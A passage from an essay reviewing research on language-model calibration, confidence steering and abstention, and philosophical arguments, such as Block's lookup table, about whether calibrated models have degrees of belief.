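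In the paper's main comparison, the edited model had 95 to 106% of the original model's accuracy on logical reasoning, 74 to 86% on recalling facts from memory and 66 to 74% on arithmetic. On one school math problem, the edited model used the same words as the original to work out correctly that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

The model may have made that mistake because it lost stored sums, or because it lost a precise calculation routine that few texts need. Merullo and colleagues leave the question open. Their edit removes whatever the model rarely uses, which includes more than memorized text. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) summarizes the result as reasoning-like structure at high curvature and memorized samples at low curvature, but the arithmetic results don't support such a clean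 separation.

An answer that the edit leaves unchanged may also come from memory, since a model can learn a fact such as a country's largest city only from text. Accuracy on common kinds of fact like this one hardly changed, while accuracy on who runs a company fell by 78%. The model uses the components behind common facts on many texts, so those components rank high and the edit keeps them.

The fall in recall is not strong evidence for the curvature theory either, because a cruder edit reduced recall about as much, to 3.0% on the passages and 17.5% on the quotations. That edit cut the weakest parts of the weight matrices without measuring curvature. The unedited model provides better evidence. At the input to one layer, memorized passages activated the lowest-ranked half of the components 23% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly.

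### The missing test of calibration

Merullo and colleagues did not measure calibration after the edit. Besides measuring perplexity, they checked whether the edited model ranked the most likely next tokens in much the same order as the original, and they deliberately did not compare the probabilities. Perplexity reflects both accuracy and calibration, so its rise doesn't show which of them got worse.

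The missing experiment is to measure both models' calibration on the same questions, grouping sampled answers by meaning. TriviaQA would be a good choice because the edit reduced accuracy on it from 78.0% to 64.8%. If the original model is calibrated, its average confidence is 0.78. If average confidence stayed there after the edit, the ECE would be at least 0.13, and the model would lack a working signal that it had lost the facts. If confidence instead fell to about 0.65 and still separated right answers from wrong ones, the mechanism that produces it would have survived the removal of the facts, as expected of a general uncertainty signal. The separation matters more than the average, because a weakened memory of the facts might also lower average confidence by spreading probability over more answers.

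Poor calibration after the edit would be hard to interpret. Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be calibrated because training has removed the errors that are easy to correct. The edit moves the model away from the weights that training found, so almost any damage could upset its calibration. The edit could also disturb confidence directly. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identified neurons in small models that make the output less certain, some of them by moving it towards the frequencies of tokens in the training text. The experiment would therefore need a control model with random weight changes that raise perplexity by the same amount. It should also test the original model on trivia hard enough that it also gets 65% right.

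In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) used controls of this kind to study a different sort of edit. He changed 1,000 facts in Qwen2.5 7B, then asked the model about other facts while giving it documents that agreed or disagreed with its memorized answer. He measured the model's confidence in its choice by the difference between the log probabilities of the two candidate answers. One editing method left accuracy on MMLU unchanged at 62.75% but raised the error rate on the document questions, averaged over all possible confidence cut-offs, by 10.7 percentage points. Random weight changes of the same size raised that error rate by 0.5 points.

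An edit can thus preserve accuracy on a standard benchmark and still damage the ranking of answers by confidence. The edit also roughly tripled perplexity. Anand also tested random changes severe enough to raise perplexity nearly as much. These changes increased the error rate by 8.8 points but also cut MMLU accuracy to 37%.

### Answering or abstaining

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's confidence affects what it does. Each model first answered SimpleQA questions that had been given four options, and it had to choose one. Its confidence was the probability of that choice, rescaled using separate questions to improve calibration. The model then saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain.

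GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence from the first round predicted which questions it would skip. A 0.1 rise in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, and at 0.77 the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. The standardized effect of confidence was 0.99, about ten times that of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how closely Wikipedia text matched it.

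But GPT-4o used this information inefficiently. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. If that held on the test questions, the 43.4% of first-round answers it was most confident in must have been at least 81% correct, well above the 69.1% accuracy it achieved by choosing which questions to answer.

Prediction doesn't establish cause, so Kumaran and colleagues also steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a "high-confidence" vector, which they added to or subtracted from the activations just before the model answered 500 other questions.

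| Steering | Abstained (%) | Right, among questions answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards low confidence | 66.5 | 59.2 |
| None | 28.2 | not given |
| Strongest towards high confidence | 7.0 | 53.7 |

The vector has a large and clearly causal effect on behaviour, but it is less clear that it represents confidence in being right. Kumaran and colleagues built it from the gap between the best answer's probability and the probability of abstaining, so it could simply be a direction for answering rather than abstaining. They estimate that 67% of the effect came from probability shifting from abstention to the real options, and 26% from a change in how confidence relates to the decision. But abstaining in this test means choosing option 5, so that shift in probability is very nearly the outcome itself. A vector built from activations in the first round, when abstaining was not an option,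 would give a cleaner test.

The accuracy figures also suggest that the vector, on which Gemma's abstention depends, has little to do with correctness. Assuming Gemma kept its answers to the questions it had already answered under low-confidence steering, it got about 51% of the additional questions right, compared with 59% of the original ones. In a separate analysis of the first round, a probe on Gemma's activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59.

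Familiarity is another candidate for such a signal. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity*, found directions in activation space that indicate whether a model recognizes a person or a film. Steering along these directions could make the model refuse questions about familiar entities, or invent facts about unfamiliar ones that it would normally have declined to discuss. Kumaran and colleagues did not include name recognition among their alternative explanations, so it may account for part of the effect of confidence.

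Steering can also change how a reply begins without changing how it ends. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, steering Qwen3 1.7B towards refusal made it start its replies with typical refusal phrases, but only about a third of the replies ended as refusals. Forcing the same opening words without changing the activations gave the same refusal rate. In the experiment with Gemma, the whole reply was a single number, so the results could not show whether steering had changed the model's decision or only its first token.

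### Stated confidence and correctness

The models' stated confidence also predicted whether they abstained, even after allowing for token probability, although it was a worse guide to correctness. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers traced where it comes from. Gemma 3 27B read a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then rated its confidence. When the researchers replaced the activations at the line break directly after the answer with those from a low-confidence question, the rating fell. The reverse replacement raised it. The same replacement one token later had no such effect.

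Another experiment, with a shorter prompt, prevented the token just before the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer. This changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did. Blocking that token's access to the line break changed it in about 21%. The model seems to evaluate its answer as soon as the answer is complete, before it has to give a rating. The activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures of token probability together explained 10%.

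Probes could also decode correctness and stated confidence at other tokens, including the one after the line break, where steering and replacement had no effect. Information that a probe can decode at some point in the network may therefore have no effect on the model's rating.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compared the directions for correctness and stated confidence in base and post-trained versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Miao and Ungar sampled 50 answers to each question and measured accuracy as the share that were right. They trained one linear probe to predict this share and another to predict the confidence the model stated when it rated a question without solving it. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation on test questions, and the confidence probe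 explained up to 85%. The cosine similarity of the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the directions were almost at right angles.

Unrelated directions would be expected to lie at nearly right angles, because each layer of this model has 3,584 activations and two random directions in so large a space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Two probes can also read the same information along different directions, so Miao and Ungar repeated the comparison with ten directions for each quantity. After they removed all ten correctness directions, a probe for stated confidence kept 96 to 99% of its predictive power. When they removed the ten confidence directions instead, the correctness probe kept 72 to 96%. The two signals are therefore largely but not completely separate.

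The angle also depends on the method and the prompt. Miao and Ungar calculated each direction as a difference between average activations. The cosine similarity reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same response, so the two directions partly opposed each other. Different methods can find different directions even for a single quantity. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compared three directions for refusal that were 50 to 81 degrees apart, and steering along any of them made the model begin most of its wrong answers with a refusal phrase.

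Miao and Ungar steered only along the direction for stated confidence. On mathematics problems, this moved Llama 3.1 8B's average rating from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%, depending on the strength and sign of the steering. They then used the correctness probe to set a target for each question and steered the model until its rating matched the target. ECE on mathematics fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

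Miao and Ungar conclude that these models have the information they need for calibrated ratings but fail to express it. The probe results do show that information about accuracy is present, at least on questions like those used in training. But some of it may concern only the question, and Miao and Ungar did not compare their probes with predictors based on the question's features alone. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a correctness probe on Qwen3 1.7B beat the best such predictor by 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, the margin was 21 to 25 points on two trivia sets.

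The improvement in ECE doesn't show that the models use the correctness signal, because the probe and the steering connected it to the rating. Training may be able to make that connection. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state calibrated confidence and found that the change was mainly in the late layers, which is consistent with better use of a signal that was already there. A direct test would be to steer a model without this training along its correctness direction and see whether that changes its ratings or its decisions to abstain. The test would also be worth repeating in larger models, since Miao and Ungar note that the two directions may be less separate there.

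## From calibrated probabilities to degrees of belief

An internal quantity that affects a model's decisions plays part of the role of a belief. Whether it is a belief may also depend on how the model computes it. The best-known argument for that view is in Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which argues against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block imagined a machine with a lookup table, written by a huge team of programmers, of every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one side always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

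Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can reply sensibly to anything. He draws the general lesson, which he calls psychologism, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, Block's example does not refute behaviourism, though the machine is still not intelligent.

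The same argument applies to credences. Imagine a table that pairs every yes-or-no question with a probability chosen by excellent forecasters. The table is calibrated, so the answer is yes to about 70% of the questions assigned 0.7. It stays calibrated on new topics and under changed rules, because the forecasters considered those questions too. If a system can look up a reply without intelligence, it can also look up a probability without having a degree of belief, just as the table lists a probability for "Will it rain in Paris on 3 May 2031?" without believing anything about the weather.

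### Could such a table exist?

The most common objection is that Block's machine is physically impossible. Block uses an estimate of $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives $10^{1500}$ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

A table of credences for single questions would be far smaller. On Block's figures it needs $10^{15}$ entries, and at one byte per probability, a data centre could easily store the resulting petabyte. Filling the table would be harder, since a million people who each judged one question per second, day and night, would need 32 years.

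But language models also give probabilities after long prompts that contain documents or worked examples. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) roughly estimates that there are $10^{367}$ possible messages of up to 500 characters, even with tight limits on unusual words, which is too many for any physical table to have an entry for each.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence. This is a good reply, but it limits what the argument can establish about real systems. The credence table shows that calibration doesn't guarantee credences, but not that a calibrated system of realistic size lacks them.

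Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts Block's logical point but adds the condition that the machine's storage must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. He argues that a conversation can be strong evidence that a machine meets this condition. If a machine could handle fewer than half of all possible tests, the probability that it would pass more than 75% of $k$ randomly chosen tests is below $e^{-k/16}$, or about 1 in 500 for 100 tests. Since no physical table could cover half of the possible conversations, a machine that passes is almost certainly not a table. But the argument requires a random sample of all possible tests, and benchmark questions come from a few familiar subjects and may have leaked.

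*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) turns the same idea into a scale. A table's score is the base-2 logarithm of its number of entries divided by the number of bits it stores. The petabyte table of credences would score about $50/(8 \times 10^{15})$, which is practically zero. But a system can be compact without believing anything. For example, Church and Gale's word counts gave calibrated probabilities to 160 billion unseen word pairs without storing a number for each.

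### Whose intelligence is it?

Another reply is that the table succeeds because its compilers were intelligent. Block agrees that if his machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Similarly, the 0.7 in a credence table records a forecaster's credence. But Block adds that his argument doesn't depend on this origin. A machine with the same list that came into existence by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple.

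The many people who wrote a language model's training text are its nearest equivalent to a compiler. Where the model copies how often they gave each answer, they deserve much of the credit for its calibration. But nobody wrote down a probability for each question it might face. Block accepts that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, even though people built it. GPT-4's improvement in base 9 after 16 worked examples is closer to that case than to the recorded pun.

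McDermott argues that even a lookup table might have mental states. Suppose a program accurately models a person's mind and has that person's beliefs. An automatic procedure could work out all the program's possible responses over the next hour and rewrite it, step by step, as an enormous table of if-then rules. The program's behaviour would never change, and McDermott sees no step at which its mental states would disappear. A credence table compiled in this way might therefore have credences.

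This argument depends on the lack of a clear boundary, which is weak evidence that the two ends are alike. There is also no clear point at which a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed one at a time. The rewriting may also remove something important. In the original program, one estimate of the chance of rain could affect a forecast, a bet and the choice of a coat, while in the finished table each of these responses is a separate entry.

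### Literal tables and compressed associations

A literal table can't answer a question it doesn't contain. As Yetman points out, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give 13 × 12. He uses an experiment on the board game Othello to show that some networks are not such tables. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They left a quarter of the tree of possible games out of the training data, yet 99.98% of the network's moves on ordinary games were legal.

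A looser kind of table can handle some new items. In Yetman's example, a translation program stores "kitten" with the French *chaton* and "cat" with *chat*. It has never encountered "kitty", but it translates the word as *chaton* because "kitty" shares more pairs of letters with "kitten" than with "cat".

Credences could work the same way. A program might sort questions by their wording and store how often a model was right about each type, say 80% for film directors and 10% for athletes' birthplaces. It would be calibrated on new questions about directors if those questions were about as hard as the old ones. For a question about chemistry, it would use the percentage for the closest type it had, which could be badly wrong. Evidence against a literal table is therefore not evidence against compressed associations like these.

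Yetman argues that this kind of approximate, similarity-based retrieval is compatible with representation, because the program's categories are themselves learned representations of its input. Even if that is right, a program could represent a question's wording without representing how likely an answer is to be true.

A single network can also move from memorization to a general method. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. The network first memorized its training examples, then learned a general method, and finally lost the memorized answers.

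### The cases compared

The table sets the main experiments against the three hypotheses. "Open" means that a result fits a hypothesis without favouring it over the others.

| Case | Stored association | Similarity-based association | General uncertainty signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church and Gale: word counts | Shows that counts can be calibrated | Shows that this can extend to unseen pairs | No bearing |
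| Nakkiran and colleagues: base models on open questions | Weakened for the questions, open for the facts | Open | Open |
| Ni and colleagues: confidence and fact frequency | Some support | Some support | Open, since the signal could respond to familiarity |
| Wu and colleagues: arithmetic in base 9 | Weakened as an account of answers | Some support as an account of answers | Open, since they didn't measure confidence |
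| *PaCoST*: rephrased benchmark questions | Support for a small effect | Open | Open |
| Metaculus: live forecasts | Weakened | Open | Open |
| Kadavath and colleagues: training on trivia, tests on other tasks | Weakened | Support from the loss of calibration | Support from ranking on some tasks |
| Yax and colleagues: models trained to predict their own accuracy | Support on the training questions only | Some support near those questions | Partial support, since consistency carries over but misses repeated errors |
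| Stacey and colleagues: probes on new datasets | Open | Support | Weakened as an account of what these probes read |
| Merullo and colleagues: removal of memorized text | Open, since they didn't measure calibration | Open | Open |
| Kumaran and colleagues: steering and abstention | No bearing | No bearing | Support for a causal role, not for a link to correctness |

Stored association accounts for some of the confidence on familiar items, but it is the least adequate as a complete explanation. None of the results clearly supports a general signal that is calibrated on every kind of question.

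The hypothesis of similarity-based association has persisted partly because it is hard to refute. Any new question resembles some old one in some respect, so its defenders can explain almost any success after the fact. The hypothesis makes a prediction only if researchers choose a measure of similarity in advance, as Yax and colleagues did with their embedding model. The correlation they found depended heavily on where they placed the probe.

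### Two tempting inferences

A model's calibration does not show that it has credences, since counting tables are calibrated on text from their own source and nobody thinks they believe anything.

Calibration might still be evidence of credences without proving them. Its strength as evidence depends on how likely the same result would be without credences. On questions from the training source, a lookup table would be just as well calibrated, so good calibration there hardly favours either explanation. If, on tasks with changed rules, a system with credences had a 60% chance of being calibrated and a system with only associations had a 10% chance, good calibration would multiply the odds in favour of credences by six. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the choice of questions can matter more than a very low ECE.

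Conversely, poor calibration on new questions doesn't by itself show that a model has no credences. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fall short of a standard that applies to them, whereas a toaster is arational because the standard doesn't apply to it. Someone who is 90% sure of things that are true half the time is overconfident, and only someone with beliefs can be overconfident in that sense.

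Consistency tracking doesn't rule out degrees of belief either. Human confidence showed a similar pattern in Caziot and Mamassian's experiment, and nobody concludes that the participants had no degrees of belief.

Many of the failures on new questions are also failures of something researchers added to the model. If a probe trained on trivia fails on mathematics, the model may still have a usable estimate that the probe doesn't detect. A confidence score that hardly ever changes, like that of the *CALIBER* comparison model, is a more serious problem. It carries almost no information about any particular answer, so there is little reason to treat it as a degree of belief in that answer.

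### Keeling and Street's three claims

Keeling and Street separate three issues that people often confuse when they talk about a model's "confidence". Their semantic claim is that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally. These researchers can't just be describing next-token probabilities, because they also attribute confidence in statements about films or physics. They also want more than a useful number, since many say they want models to be honest about their internal states, and some warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. Keeling and Street accept that there may be exceptions, and an engineer who only needs a reliable warning of errors could well be one.

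Their metaphysical claim is that language models may plausibly have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. By credences they mean mental states that, together with desires, cause behaviour. Such states might best explain how a model finds its way around a place described in text, but learned patterns in language might explain it too. Probes that predict from activations whether a statement is true are inconclusive too, because they would also work if the model had desires about the statements whose strength happened to correlate with truth. Even a belief-like representation of truth might not come in degrees.

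The epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, current techniques may fail to measure them. Keeling and Street raise a different problem for each technique.

A model samples its words, so the percentage it states is partly a matter of chance. A researcher can ask the same question many times and look at the whole distribution of answers, so this randomness alone is a weak objection to treating stated percentages as degrees of belief.

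Repeated sampling has the problem that its results depend on settings the user chooses. One of these is temperature, $T$, which changes the token probabilities to

$$p_k' = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_i p_i^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3 at a temperature of 1. The first answer's probability becomes 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.60 at a temperature of 2, although the network is unchanged. Keeling and Street suggest using the training temperature, normally 1, and sampling from all the tokens, but they still see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should reveal a credence. People don't usually give answers in proportion to their confidence. Someone who is 70% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia will say "Canberra" every time they are asked.

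Language models assign probabilities to tokens, but credences apply to propositions, so researchers need a rule to derive one from the other. Using only the probability of "Yes" ignores other affirmative answers, such as "sure" and "absolutely". Adding up the probabilities of all affirmative words ignores the probability that the model gives to irrelevant replies. Dividing that sum by the total probability of affirmative and negative words solves this problem but leaves out "probably" and "perhaps", which also express attitudes to the proposition. The result can also change when the researcher rewords the question.

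Hofweber and colleagues adopt the third rule as their definition of a model's credence:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Here $as(p)$ is the total probability of all the ways to say yes to "Is it the case that $p$?", and $ds(p)$ is the total for all the ways to say no. If these are 0.56 and 0.14, the credence is 0.8. The definition leaves out phrases such as "I am quite sure", on the view that they are comments on the speaker's own state, which should match the credence but don't help to define it. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of "probably", but it doesn't solve the problem of rewording, since the definition relies on one form of the question. Small differences between wordings might be tolerable, as they are in people, but if the number moved from 0.8 to 0.3, it would be hard to say which one was the model's credence.

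### What else a credence requires

Hofweber and colleagues also argue that a belief must have truth as its standard of correctness. A false belief is defective, but someone who imagines being a chef has made no mistake if they aren't one. A base model's internal states only have to help predict text, including false text, so Hofweber and colleagues conclude that base models generally have no beliefs. Post-training that rewards truthfulness could make truth the standard for a model's states, although human raters can only reward what they think is true.

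On this view, good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for having beliefs. Base models tend to have better-calibrated token probabilities than post-trained models but lack beliefs, which post-trained models may have.

Many philosophers think that credences should also be coherent, so that a credence of 0.7 in rain goes with 0.3 in no rain. The philosopher James Joyce defended this requirement in 1998 on grounds of accuracy. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. The sum of the squared errors is 0.45 if it rains and 0.65 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would reduce these to 0.405 and 0.605, so they are more accurate whether or not it rains. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever happens.

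Calibration does not ensure coherence. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to each of 20 statements, 14 of which are true. It then gives 0.5 to ten of their negations, five of which are true, and 0.1 to the other ten, one of which is true. The model is perfectly calibrated on every group, but its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1.2 or 0.8 instead of 1.

Most of the experiments in the comparison don't test coherence, because they score each question separately. *PaCoST* comes closest because it compares a model's confidence in two wordings of the same claim, which should be equal for a coherent believer. The differences it found were small. Hofweber and colleagues describe related work in which researchers trained a model on text whose consistency they controlled. The model's probabilities tracked how inconsistent the text was. Hofweber and colleagues take this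 as a mostly favourable sign for rationality, although a table of counts would also track the inconsistency.

Credences should also change in response to evidence. If a report is four times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false, a credence of 0.5 should rise to 0.8. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that this requirement applies to current language models, because a system without perception has no clear equivalent of evidence. That seems too strict for a model that can read documents in its prompt, since people also learn from what others write. The model that El Lahib and colleagues tested forecast much better when it could read pages that revealed the outcomes. Its probabilities moved in the right direction overall, but a better Brier score alone doesn't show whether each change was the right size.

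Finally, a credence should guide action together with the stakes. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, answering has a positive expected score whenever confidence is above 0.5. If a wrong answer loses three points, the threshold rises to 0.75. The steering experiment on abstention is relevant to this condition, although steering may have changed a tendency to answer rather than confidence in being right.

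A large enough table could meet all these behavioural conditions. Its designers could make the probabilities coherent and add an entry for every combination of evidence, question and stakes. Block extends his machine to a robot that acts as a person would in every situation. But the table has no single estimate that serves many uses. If someone changed its entry for the probability of rain from 0.7 to 0.2, its entries for advice about umbrellas would stay the same.

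Yetman similarly points out that a map of Toronto helps to explain how someone gets from any part of the city to any other, not just how they follow one route. An internal credence should likewise help to explain many kinds of behaviour. Researchers could test this by changing one internal quantity and checking whether a model's stated percentage, its bets and its decisions to abstain or look for more information all change to match. Miao and Ungar's results suggest that some small models would fail this test, because their directions for correctness and stated confidence were largely separate.
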